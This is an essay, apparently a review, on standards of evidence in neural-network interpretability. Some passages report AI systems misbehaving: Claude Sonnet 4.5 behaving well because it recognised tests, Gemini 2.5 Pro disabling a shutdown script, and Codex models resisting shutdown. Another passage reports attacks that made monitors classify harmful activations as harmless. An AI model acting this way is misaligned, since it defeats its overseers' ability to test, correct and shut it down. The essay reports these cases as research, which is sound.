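The coders agreed 57% of the time on whether a paper discloses its assumptions. Given how often each of them used each label, they would have agreed about 42% of the time by chance, so κ is (0.57 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42), or about 0.26. κ was 0.43 for validation scores, 0.52 for falsifiability and 0.56 for the type of claim. When another person recoded the 30 papers, the disclosure labels matched the agreed ones barely more often than chance would predict (κ = 0.08). Lin and Liu argue that the low figures support their view, since a clear statement of assumptions would be easy to spot, but a vague rubric would also produce low figures.

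A more serious problem is that the coders of the 30 papers saw only titles, abstracts and details such as venue and year. Nobody can tell from an abstract whether the main text has a section on assumptions, so the finding that none of the 30 papers had one, which Lin and Liu treat as their most robust, was close to certain before the coding began. Abstracts also have room for a headline score but seldom for caveats, which probably inflates the counts of 19 and 26.

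Somebody did search the main text of the remaining ten papers. Lin and Liu chose these papers deliberately and say that the sample can't show how common the problem is. The label "identification assumptions" comes from economics, so its absence from a list of headings is unsurprising, and six of the ten papers did discuss assumptions somewhere. Still, five of the ten, a group that includes some of the field's most influential papers, offered a validation score as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true. Lin and Liu released their evidence for each coding, so readers can check whether a paper was misread.

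### A rule borrowed from economics

Economists who claim that a training course raises wages can seldom assign people to the course at random. They have to assume, for example, that among people with the same recorded age and schooling, those who enrolled would have earned no more without the course than those who didn't enrol. They also have to assume that one person's enrolment doesn't affect other people's wages. By convention they write these assumptions down, so a reader who suspects that ambitious people enrol more often knows which assumption to challenge. Lin and Liu note that this convention gave disputes about causes in economics a common form, though it did not end them.

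They propose a similar rule for interpretability. Researchers would state in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim and, if so, what strategy supports it. In the main text, they would number the assumptions and give the evidence for each. They would test each core assumption, show how the conclusions change if it is false, or say what finding would count against it. They would also discuss what remains of the conclusions if key assumptions fail. For the circuit in GPT-2 Small, they would list three assumptions: the circuit includes every route by which the model solves the task, patching does not activate other routes, and the difference in logits captures the behaviour of interest.

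The parallel with economics is imperfect, because economists need their assumptions mostly to make up for experiments they can't run. Interpretability researchers can run theirs, and they need no further assumption to say that changing an activation changed the answer. Lin and Liu therefore overstate their case when they call disclosing assumptions a logical requirement of any causal claim. Researchers do need assumptions for the claim that makes a paper interesting, which is that the component is the network's mechanism for the task.

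Lin and Liu answer three objections. The first is that interpretability is engineering, and they reply that the rule covers only papers that use causal language. A researcher can therefore easily avoid the rule by deleting the word "causal" while giving readers the same impression. The second is that the rule is premature, and they reply that it imposes no particular theory of causation. The third is that the new sections could turn into boilerplate. They concede this and want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions from filler.

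### Grades for four families of methods

*Rigorous Interpretation* judges methods rather than papers, and finds that none of the four families it grades meets all three of its standards.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | maybe | no | maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | yes | maybe | no |
| Attention | no | no | no |
| Probing | maybe | yes | maybe |

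A concept bottleneck model is a network trained to reach its answer through concepts named by experts, such as visible signs of arthritis in a knee X-ray. An expert can correct a concept and see whether the diagnosis improves. "Attention" refers to explanations based on how strongly a model links each token to the others.

The grades appear in the paper's conclusion without a rubric, a scoring procedure or any mention of coders, so they are best read as the considered opinion of seven researchers. The body of the paper gives reasons for some of them: interventions on features often affect several behaviours, the same intervention works on one input but not on a similar one, and different features can seem to control the same behaviour. It adds that the features found by sparse autoencoders can depend on the training data.

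It also shows why fit is not enough, using the example of a translation model whose training texts mention only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that is active for "doctor" and leads to masculine words in Spanish might represent the profession or the sex. Its behavior is biased only if it represents the profession, because the model is then inferring sex from occupation. No amount of data like the training texts can show which it represents, but a sentence about a female doctor could.

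The table is barely relevant to the experiments that supporters of the natural-science view rely on most. It includes no grade for circuits or activation patching. Concept bottleneck models are interpretable by design, so using one is different from working out what an ordinary network has learned.

### What a full claim about a mechanism requires

Hu and colleagues offer something more useful than a grade. They set out a series of principles, most of them illustrated with problems that neuroscientists met earlier, and each marks an inference that a researcher has to justify before she can claim a mechanism. They number the principles from 0:

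- Principle 0 concerns measurement. She has to ask how much of the result comes from the way she measured it, since a different corrupted input or score can change what patching appears to show.
- Principle 1 concerns the unit of study. Neurons, features, circuits and whole populations of neurons are rival hypotheses about where the explanation lies. In the prefrontal cortex, experimenters could still read off what task an animal was doing after they had excluded the individually selective neurons.
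- Principle 2 separates information that is present from information that the system uses. Experimenters can decode the category of an object from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it.
- Principle 3 separates mattering from having a particular role. When experimenters suddenly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song is disrupted at once, yet birds with permanent damage there recover. The sudden change had disturbed circuits downstream as well.
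- Principle 4 concerns organisation. Before a delayed movement, both halves of a mouse's motor cortex show preparatory activity. After experimenters briefly silenced one half, the activity quickly recovered. After they silenced both, it had not recovered by the end of the delay. Either half can therefore hold the plan and restore it in the other, which no study of one half alone could have shown.
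- Principle 5 asks what stays the same across training runs, tasks and models. The algorithm may persist while the components that carry it out change, in which case she should return to principle 1 and choose a different unit.

Anthropic's experiment with the spider and the ant covers much of this list. The success and timing of the swap show that the model was using the information and support a particular role for it. They don't show which parts of the model turn an animal into a number of legs, or how those parts are connected. Swaps of this kind worked in most trials on all three Claude models, which is evidence about what stays the same.

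Hu and colleagues don't expect any one study to cover everything, so they fault a paper only when its conclusion goes beyond what the steps it has taken can support. They give examples of this but don't count how many papers do it. They also describe how neuroscientists once offered cells that respond to faces as an answer to how the brain represents objects, then spent decades finding out how much that left unexplained. They think research on image networks has followed a remarkably similar path.

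### Unclear concepts

Even a careful experiment is weak evidence for a claim that nobody has defined. Williams and colleagues argue this using research on lying. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes to read from a language model's activations whether a statement was true, and described this as extracting the model's "internal belief". On the standard philosophical account, a liar asserts something that she does not believe. A lie detector for models therefore has to find what the model believes, if it believes anything, whereas a probe for truth may detect only information that the model carries without using. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann raised this objection and also found that the probes generalised badly. Marks and Tegmark later built new datasets to address the poor generalisation and used interventions to address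 the objection about unused information.

Claims about introspection have a similar history. Early studies checked whether a model's reports about itself were accurate. But they might be accurate only because the model was trained on text about language models, much as someone might describe her own liver correctly from a textbook. Binder and colleagues therefore tested whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first one's outputs does. Later work at Anthropic altered models' internal states directly. According to Lederman and Mahowald, the results show that a model can detect a change but has no direct access to what changed. Each of these distinctions led to a different experiment, which is good evidence for Williams and colleagues' view that philosophy can help, and shows that researchers respond to this kind of criticism.

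Critics disagree about what it means that larger sparse autoencoders tend to split a feature into several finer ones. Lin and Liu say that claims based on sparse autoencoders assume that the features are the model's own, so they count splitting as evidence against those claims. Williams and colleagues question whether a network has one true set of features. Biologists study molecules, cells, organs and whole animals, and no one level is the real one. If networks are like this, splitting refutes only an assumption that researchers never needed. Researchers would still have to show that the features they chose help to explain, predict and change what the model does.

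### Exploration before testing

A natural reply to all these critics is that young sciences explore before they test, an idea that philosophers of science take seriously. In *Entering New Fields*, Steinle (1997) called experiments not driven by a specific theory "exploratory experimentation". Scientists typically do such experiments when they lack a theory or even a set of concepts. Many of his cases come from the early study of electricity and magnetism.

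In *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology*, Elliott (2007) draws four characteristics of exploratory experimentation from Steinle's work. The experimenter varies the conditions systematically, looks for regularities of the form "if this, then that", often has to revise concepts or invent new ones, and tries to reduce the set-up to what the effect requires. Elliott's example is research on the dangers of very small particles. Toxicologists were used to measuring a dose by mass. When they varied many properties of these particles, they found that a smaller mass could be equally or more harmful if its total surface area was larger. This finding was valuable whether or not anyone had predicted it.

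Exploratory experimentation continued after the nineteenth century. Burian (2008), in *On microRNA and the Need for Exploratory Experimentation in Post-Genomic Molecular Biology*, defends it for the study of microRNAs, small molecules that help regulate genes through extremely complex networks. Franklin (2005), in *Exploratory Experiments*, observes that biologists with "wide" instruments, which measure many things at once, move away from testing single hypotheses because exploring is more efficient. A sparse autoencoder with millions of features is a wide instrument in this sense.

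This defence applies to much of interpretability. Nobody predicted the neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other. Polysemantic neurons led researchers to stop treating the neuron as the basic unit and to look for directions instead, which is the kind of conceptual revision Steinle describes. Requiring every observation to meet a set threshold would have hindered this work.

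Calling the work exploratory does not excuse cherry-picking, however. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists cherry-picking among the field's problems, along with missing baselines such as comparisons with random activations. A researcher who reports only the inputs on which her method works has not varied the conditions systematically, so she fails to meet Steinle's standard as well as Popper's.

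It is also unclear how much exploration can justify. Beauchemin and Staley ask whether exploratory practice supports scientific claims at all, or whether philosophers have merely described it. The answer probably depends on the claim. Systematic exploration can support the claim that changing a particular activation changes the answer. It can also suggest that the activation is part of a mechanism, but the observations that suggested this idea are poor evidence for it. *The Dilemma of Case Studies Resolved* describes one way scientists get better evidence. They reach the same theoretical entity by several independent means, often from different disciplines, which helps correct the biases of each.

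The argument that the field is young also gets weaker with time. Steinle (2002) opens *Challenging Established Concepts* with a passage on how experiments become better defined as a field matures. Interpretability has used features and circuits as working concepts since at least 2020, and a sparse autoencoder has a theory of features built into it, so the field no longer fits Steinle's description of a period without concepts. The argument fails altogether once somebody wants to act on a result. A developer who plans to use a probe to catch a model lying needs to know how often the probe misses lies and raises false alarms on kinds of statement absent from its training data.

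## The view that it should be judged by a different standard

A developer who relies on a probe to catch a model lying may not care why the probe works, as long as it does. Some researchers would judge all of interpretability this way, by whether its methods work. A more radical objection is that large networks are the wrong kind of system to explain by their parts. People often make both arguments together, but either could be right without the other.

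### Judging explanations by what they let people do

In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a 2023 series of posts, Stephen Casper made the practical argument that researchers should judge an interpretability tool by whether it helps engineers with real problems, such as finding faults in a network. He also argued that they should compare it with other ways of doing the same job. Olah and colleagues had wanted to judge a statement about a neuron by whether it was true, but by Casper's standard, a true statement has little value if it helps nobody.

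Google DeepMind's interpretability team later applied a test of this kind to its own work. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how closely an autoencoder could reconstruct activations using a given number of features. That score improved, but nobody knew whether a better score meant a more useful autoencoder. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported results on detecting prompts in which a user asks for something harmful, a task that anyone can describe without mentioning interpretability.

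They compared two kinds of detector on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google: an ordinary probe, which could use all of a layer's activations, and a detector that could use only a few features from a sparse autoencoder. They expected the ordinary probe to do at least as well on familiar kinds of prompt, but thought the second might do better on unfamiliar ones, because a detector limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

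The training set had 4,046 prompts and the unfamiliar set had 3,850. The unfamiliar prompts came from different sources and included new jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get a model to help with something it would normally refuse. Some were harmless requests that looked harmful. For example, a model can repeat a dangerous request in capital letters without helping anyone carry it out.

The researchers scored the ordinary probe by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and above 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A detector based on the best single feature could not fit the training set. A detector using about 20 features fit the training set and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on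 the unfamiliar ones. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem was that the autoencoder lost information. When Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary probe on the rewritten activations instead of the originals, its score on unfamiliar prompts was 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower with the autoencoder they had adapted to chat. On familiar test prompts, its score was only about 0.002 lower.

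The autoencoder did help them find a fault in their data. One of the best features for separating the two groups of prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and they realised that only the harmless group contained questions. They removed this difference before the main comparison, and removing it probably helped the ordinary probe as well.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) were able to find similar faults without an autoencoder. They also tried combining autoencoders with other methods, but no combination consistently beat the other methods alone. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they report that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once they built a strong enough competing method. The two studies share two authors, Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, so they are not fully independent. But both groups had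 wanted autoencoders to succeed, which makes their negative results more credible.

### What the failure was evidence of

Sam Marks, who has used sparse autoencoders in his own research, objected that these experiments test whether detectors generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, not whether an autoencoder has found the right features. He argued that the hypothesis about detectors might be false for reasons unrelated to autoencoders, so even a perfect autoencoder might not give a detector that works better on unfamiliar prompts.

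Smith and colleagues had considered something similar: "harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of a few concepts inside the model, especially since it depends partly on the values of the people who label the prompts. Alternatively, the autoencoder might have missed the relevant concepts, or learned the accidental patterns just as well as the real ones. Their data do not separate these possibilities. A member of the team replied to Marks that people who justify autoencoders on practical grounds should expect them to help with tasks that matter, such as detecting harmful intent.

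Both have a point, because they are judging different claims. The result is good evidence against using these autoencoders to detect harmful prompts when labelled examples are available, but much weaker evidence about whether their features are real.

Marks also proposed a fairer test of usefulness. He and his colleagues had studied a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. They used an autoencoder to find and remove the features connected with gender, without any examples labelled by gender. An ordinary probe needs such labels, so it could not have done this. But Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, and that the task was therefore easier than he had thought.

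### The pragmatic and the ambitious camps

After the experiment, and similar results elsewhere, the Google DeepMind team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. At the end of 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team gave up the aim of completely reverse-engineering networks and proposed a different way to choose and judge research. A researcher starts with a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, then finds a proxy task, a measurable task on current models that shows whether she is getting closer to that goal. She tries the simplest methods first, even if they don't involve looking inside the model.

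The team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, largely because it had become better at recognising tests and behaving well during them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders gave nothing better despite years of work on them.

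Google DeepMind uses this case to argue that partial understanding is enough, but the case also shows why usefulness can't entirely replace truth. The direction might have contained something connected with misbehaviour as well as with tests. Subtracting the direction would then have caused misbehaviour that the model would never have shown otherwise, and the 8% would have been misleading. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened but calls it an important possibility to check. The intervention is useful for learning how Claude behaves outside tests only if the direction has been interpreted correctly.

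Another of the team's cases needed no access to the model's internals. When Gemini 2.5 Pro learned, while solving mathematics problems, that it would be shut down before it finished, it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and hypothesized that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with such an instruction, so the explanation may not cover other models.

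The researchers still formed a hypothesis and tested it with an intervention. They conclude that working with a model's internals is not inherently more rigorous, and their experiment supports this well. But a chain of thought does not always accurately show what produced an answer, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) cites this as a reason for deeper checks on mechanisms.

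Those who still want a full account are often called the ambitious camp. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao disputes claims that the project is dead, pointing to circuits that are becoming simpler and more faithful to the network. He argues that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really going on. Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, once had the same hope but, according to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, now thinks the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead.

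The camps disagree about how discoveries happen. A commenter on the DeepMind post pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories in advance, and that a rule requiring research to prove useful within ten years would have served them badly. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important insights, but it thinks too many interpretability researchers already prefer such work. It admits it finds this hard to measure.

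*The pragmatic interpretability trap* raises a different worry, that if researchers must always beat methods that ignore a model's internals, only work that improves the score will survive, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better. The DeepMind team recognizes a related danger, that a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test set but miss all the lies that matter.

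The two camps differ less on scientific method than their names suggest. When a project aims at understanding, the DeepMind team accepts a falsifiable prediction as the proxy task. For example, if a single direction controls a model's refusals, removing it should make the model answer harmful requests. Researchers who believe in complete reverse-engineering would want to run the same test. The DeepMind team also requires researchers to state the result in terms of behaviour, because a statement such as "this feature is causally meaningful" depends on the concepts being tested.

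Success does not prove an explanation, because a tool can work even when the explanation behind it is false. Navigators can find their position at sea by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth, though no such sphere exists. Researchers have likewise edited facts stored in language models at layers where their own tests had not located those facts. Usefulness is the right standard for choosing between tools, but to choose between explanations, researchers need a task on which the explanations predict different results.

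### The argument that mechanism is the wrong level

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that years of work on mechanisms have given no insight into how AI systems behave, and they blame a flawed assumption underlying the field. They doubt that anyone can reduce a system as complex as a large model to mechanisms simple enough for a person to understand. They would rather start with the system's large-scale properties and work down. Weather forecasting makes this approach attractive, since forecasters predict rain without tracking every molecule of air.

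Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim about the field's record is too strong. Researchers who looked inside CLIP could explain why it misclassified an apple with a label stuck on it, and those who studied Claude found that the model sometimes chooses a rhyme before it writes the line. The DeepMind decision of March 2025 that Hendrycks and Hiscott open with was about sparse autoencoders, a tool that can fail even if there are mechanisms to find.

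*The limited upside of interpretability* gives a more general reason for pessimism. The behaviour of some systems is computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no quicker way to predict it than to run the system. If this is true of an advanced AI system acting in a complicated environment, detailed knowledge of its parts would not help predict its behaviour, and a coarser description would be more likely to help.

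But biologists regularly face this problem and still explain things by mechanisms. No physiologist can predict every heartbeat from molecules, but the valves explain why blood flows one way through the heart, and a damaged valve explains a particular kind of heart failure. The parts of a mechanism can be as large as the explanation requires. Kästner and Crook's strategy of breaking a capacity down and building it up again need not start with the smallest parts. Much of interpretability already uses large parts, such as the "spider" direction in Claude, which is a pattern across a whole layer's activations.

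The argument about levels is therefore strongest against the hope of explaining everything. As a commenter on Gao's essay points out, a model inherits much of the detail of the world it was trained on, and no human mind can contain all of that. The DeepMind team suspects that networks have some clear structure that explains the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. If so, mechanisms would explain some behaviours well and others hardly at all.

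### One behaviour, many internal causes

A more specific argument against mechanisms comes from the philosophy of mind. A property is multiply realizable if different physical arrangements can produce it. Timekeeping is an example, because a clock can use a pendulum or a quartz crystal. If a network can produce the same behaviour through many different internal arrangements, finding one of them may reveal little about the behaviour in general.

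McGrath and colleagues (2023) found evidence of this in Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model. They measured how much each layer contributed directly to the model's answer, then removed the layer and measured how much the answer changed. The two measurements often differed. Suppose a layer adds 10 to the logit of the right answer, but removing it lowers the logit by only 3. Other layers must have made up the remaining 7, or 70%, which is about how much compensation the researchers typically found. Some networks learn to compensate for missing parts because their training randomly switches parts off, but Chinchilla 7B was not trained this way.

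Bailey and colleagues (2024) looked for alternative arrangements by adjusting the input to a model until it produced harmful text while monitors classified its activations as harmless. The attacks still produced harmful text more than 90% of the time, and the monitors caught almost none of it. The researchers then retrained a monitor on all the earlier attacks and attacked it again, and they could repeat this cycle more than 70 times.

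These results are a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on a single internal sign of danger. They also make ablation harder to interpret, since a small effect may only mean that another part of the model compensated. But they don't show that the behaviour has no mechanism, because the layers that compensate for a missing one are themselves a mechanism. Researchers can study these layers by removing several at once, much as neuroscientists learned about the mouse's motor cortex by silencing both halves.

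The second experiment also does not show that models ordinarily produce harmful text in dozens of ways, because it used an optimisation procedure to search for unusual activations. An explanation of one circuit can be correct even if other mechanisms produce the same behaviour, just as a clockmaker's explanation of a pendulum clock remains correct after she learns that quartz clocks exist. Interpretability researchers are wrong when they assume that one circuit explains a behaviour wherever it occurs, as the clockmaker would be if she claimed that every clock has a pendulum.

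### A microprocessor as a test case

Critics of brain research had asked what would happen if scientists applied their usual methods to a machine that people already understood. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried this on a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. They knew how all 3,510 transistors in the simulation were connected and could record or alter any of them. They treated the start of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

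Engineers already have a satisfying explanation of how such a chip works. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out. One part adds numbers and is built from smaller adders, which are built from logic gates, which are built from transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard methods from neuroscience would lead anyone to this explanation.

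They disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. About 45% of the transistors made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. No transistor is specialised for a game. Each of those 186 helps with some simple operation, such as addition, that one game needed at that moment and the others did not. A careless researcher might still conclude that the transistors that stopped only Donkey Kong were specific to that game.

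Observation was just as misleading. Some transistors switched on and off at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, as a neuron in the visual system might, but the five that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting it. A method for summarising the activity of all the transistors did better, finding patterns that matched the chip's clock and its memory read/write signal. Both signals are important, but finding them did not show how the chip processes information.

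Jonas and Kording had perfect recordings, a complete wiring diagram and total control, but still fell well short of understanding the microprocessor. Their result gives neuroscientists reason to worry, because they can't check their conclusions about the brain against a design. It gives interpretability researchers perhaps more reason, because it undermines the idea that complete access leads to understanding. Jonas and Kording's experiment of removing transistors closely resembles ablation, and a transistor whose activity follows brightness is like a neuron that researchers identify as informative using a probe.

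The comparison has limits. Jonas and Kording applied a fixed set of methods and did not use the results to design better experiments. Their test was also crude, since starting a game involves many operations. Interpretability researchers usually compare two prompts that differ in one word and measure a particular change in the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" and getting 6 is a much more specific result than breaking a part and seeing the whole machine stop. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that disabling transistors would have told them more if they could have isolated one computation.

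Neural networks also differ from the chip because training stores what a network learns in its weights, so it is reasonable to look there for a part with a specialised job. A game's instructions are stored outside the chip, so it would be strange to find a transistor specific to Donkey Kong. But some parts of a network may do something as general as addition, and a researcher who tests them on only one task could easily name them after that task.

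None of this supports the claim that mechanism is the wrong level. The chip has an excellent mechanistic explanation, and Jonas and Kording blame the methods for failing to find it. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, an earlier parable, describes a neuropsychologist who studies computers damaged by hammer blows to learn which parts are necessary for which functions. It concludes that neuroscience needs more theory about mechanisms.

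Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on systems whose workings are known, and interpretability researchers have begun to do this. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, on artificial data with known features, three of four leading types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation. Other researchers trained a hidden goal into a language model and asked colleagues who did not know the goal to find it. The DeepMind team admires this experiment but notes that some solutions amounted to a clever search of the training documents, which might not be possible with a real hidden goal.

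### A theory of training

Some researchers want to explain networks by how they learn. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue that a theory of training, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging. It would use mathematics to predict broad quantities, such as a network's performance over the course of training, and would ignore most details of its individual parts.

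A network with a single weight, w, shows what such a prediction looks like. Suppose training should bring w to 3, and the error to be reduced is (w − 3)²/2. Each step moves w against the slope of the error, by an amount that depends on the step size η:

new w = w − η(w − 3)

The distance from w to 3 is therefore multiplied by 1 − η at every step. If w starts at 0 and η is 0.1, the distance after ten steps is 3 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 1.05. If η is above 2, the theory predicts that w will overshoot 3 by more at every step and never settle. Anyone can check both predictions by running the training.

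Real networks have billions of weights that affect one another, so exact solutions like this are rare. Simon and colleagues point to other kinds of progress. Theorists can study what happens as networks become infinitely wide, simple empirical laws describe how performance improves with scale, and some patterns recur across very different networks. They say the obstacle is complexity, since the rules of training are all visible, and they want theorists to state openly where the theory stops working.

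This programme sets a stricter standard than most interpretability research meets, because it requires quantitative predictions derived from first principles. But Simon and colleagues do not offer it as a replacement for interpretability. They think interpretability aims to be the biology of deep learning, while learning mechanics should be its physics, and they expect each to support the other. This division makes sense because a law that predicts a model's average error does not explain why the model answered "Austin", just as the gas laws don't explain how a lung is built. Interpretability can describe the particular structures that training produces, which a general theory would then have to explain.

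A theory could also tell researchers what to look for. Jonas and Kording thought they would have done better if they had known in advance that a processor contains adders. Interpretability researchers assume that networks contain features that lie along directions, and a theory of training might show when a network should learn such features and when it should learn something else.

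## Can a claim about a network's parts be refuted?

Neuron 4e:55, which responds to both cats and cars, is the neuron researchers most often use to illustrate polysemanticity. It is in one of the later layers of InceptionV1, the image classifier that also contains the curve neurons. In 2020 Olah and colleagues made a definite claim about it, and in October 2026 one of those colleagues announced the claim was wrong. If claims about parts of a network can be refuted, it should be possible here, because the model is public, its activations are exact, and each description of the neuron fits on one line.

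### One neuron, two descriptions

Olah and colleagues concluded that the neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and "not some subtle shared feature". Their main evidence was feature visualisation, which produced images containing a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

Olah and colleagues also thought they had seen how such neurons arise. One layer of InceptionV1 contains a neuron that detects cars from windows above wheels. The next layer has no neuron for cars alone. Instead, the car neuron feeds several neurons that seem to be mainly dog detectors. The network had separated cars from dogs and then mixed them again, presumably because this takes fewer neurons. They called this superposition. It makes circuits hard to read, because if two connected neurons each have five unrelated meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible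 connections.

Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote that essay and now works at the AI startup Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. He calls this piece a working hypothesis. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary that quotes it at length, includes his account of how he changed his mind about 4e:55. He opened a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times, spent a few seconds wondering for the first time what one thing they might all show, and decided it was a V shape.

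A cat's pointed face has this shape, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds pool tables and reports that a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not activate the neuron.

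Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October, according to *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a summary by the news aggregator Head Topics. The revision clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V is what they have in common. This is a weaker claim than "it's a V-shape neuron", and the difference affects how anyone could test it.

He also reports more than a hundred other neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. If he is right, the neurons in the car circuit that looked like dog detectors with cars mixed in may instead detect this shared pose, which would explain why the network connects dogs with cars.

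### Four kinds of image

Both descriptions fit the images they were based on, so a researcher has to find images for which they predict different activations. She can sort images into four kinds by whether they contain a V shape and whether they contain a cat or a car. The table shows the average activation that each description predicts for each kind, alongside invented measurements.

| Kind of image | Prediction if it detects cats and cars | Prediction if it detects V shapes | Invented measurement |
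|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or car, with a V | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Cat or car, no V | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| V, but no cat or car | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| No V, no cat or car | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only images about which the two descriptions make different predictions can help decide between them. These are images of cats and cars without a V, such as a round-faced cat with folded ears, and of V shapes on other things, such as the corner of a pool table. The descriptions make the same predictions about cats with pointed ears and about snails' shells. Most photographs of cats show pointed ears, so a researcher could look at thousands of them and learn nothing about which description is right.

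In the invented measurements, adding a V raises the activation by 5 when a cat or car is present (from 3 to 8) and by 6 when neither is, an average of 5.5. Adding a cat or car raises it by 2 when there is a V and by 3 when there isn't, an average of 2.5. The V matters more, but the neuron also responds to cats and cars as such, so neither of the simple descriptions is right. The revised essay seems to claim roughly the same mixed response.

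The reported images of flames, pool tables and a bullet train are useful evidence against the 2020 description. The images of a dobermann and a snail's shell matter much less, since nobody had claimed that 4e:55 responds to dogs or snails. Cat legs are worth testing separately, because they were on the original list and a furry leg has no obvious V in it.

### Two readings of the change

One can see this episode as a success for the view that interpretability is a natural science. Olah and colleagues said that claims about a network should be falsifiable, and they made a falsifiable claim that ruled out a shared feature. One of them then found a shared feature, though he had good reason to defend the claim.

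It took six years, though, and the images had been available the whole time. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that he saw the pattern in about five seconds, according to Head Topics. A falsifiable claim can survive for years because nobody tries to falsify it. People had used 4e:55 as a textbook example, which probably gave them less reason to look at it again.

The less flattering reading is that "shared feature" is such a loose category that someone can find one for any set of images. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay sympathetic to Cammarata, imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, warships, insulin and several other things, then points out that all of them are made or grown in Italy. The example is meant to show that things that seem unrelated can have something in common, but it also shows how easily a clever person can come up with a connection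 afterwards.

A rough calculation shows how easy it is to find a property that a few images share by chance. Suppose a researcher can think of 200 properties, each of which fits 30% of all images, independently of the others. The probability that a particular property fits three randomly chosen images is 0.3³, or 0.027, so the probability that at least one of the 200 does is 1 − 0.973²⁰⁰, which is more than 99%. With eight random images, the probability of finding at least one such property falls to about 1%. Finding a property that three images share is therefore almost no evidence, but if the property also fits many new and varied images, the match is hard to explain as luck.

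By Popper's criterion, "4e:55 has no shared feature" is falsifiable, because a single shared feature would refute it. "4e:55 detects V shapes" is also falsifiable, because round cats might activate it just as strongly. "4e:55 has some shared feature" is not falsifiable unless someone limits what may count as a feature, because a researcher who searches and finds none may have missed a property that someone else will think of.

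*I Can See Everything* quotes Cammarata, who comes close to this last claim when he writes that polysemanticity is often "more a claim about the observer than the neuron". He means that people often call a neuron polysemantic only because nobody has a good explanation of it yet. He also names other possible causes, including bad architecture and superposition itself, so he doesn't rule out genuine mixtures.

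A neuron may seem polysemantic only because observers lack the concept that unites the things it responds to. In the discussion of *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a commenter imagines researchers studying a neuron that becomes more active when a system is warmer, and also when two separate gases mix. They decide that it must be polysemantic. Someone who has studied physics would recognise entropy, which increases in both cases. The researchers would have mistaken a gap in their own vocabulary for a fact about the network. But physicists accept entropy because it predicts what happens in thousands of other situations, and a proposed meaning for a neuron must also make successful predictions beyond the cases that suggested it, though on a smaller scale.

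### Which assumption to give up

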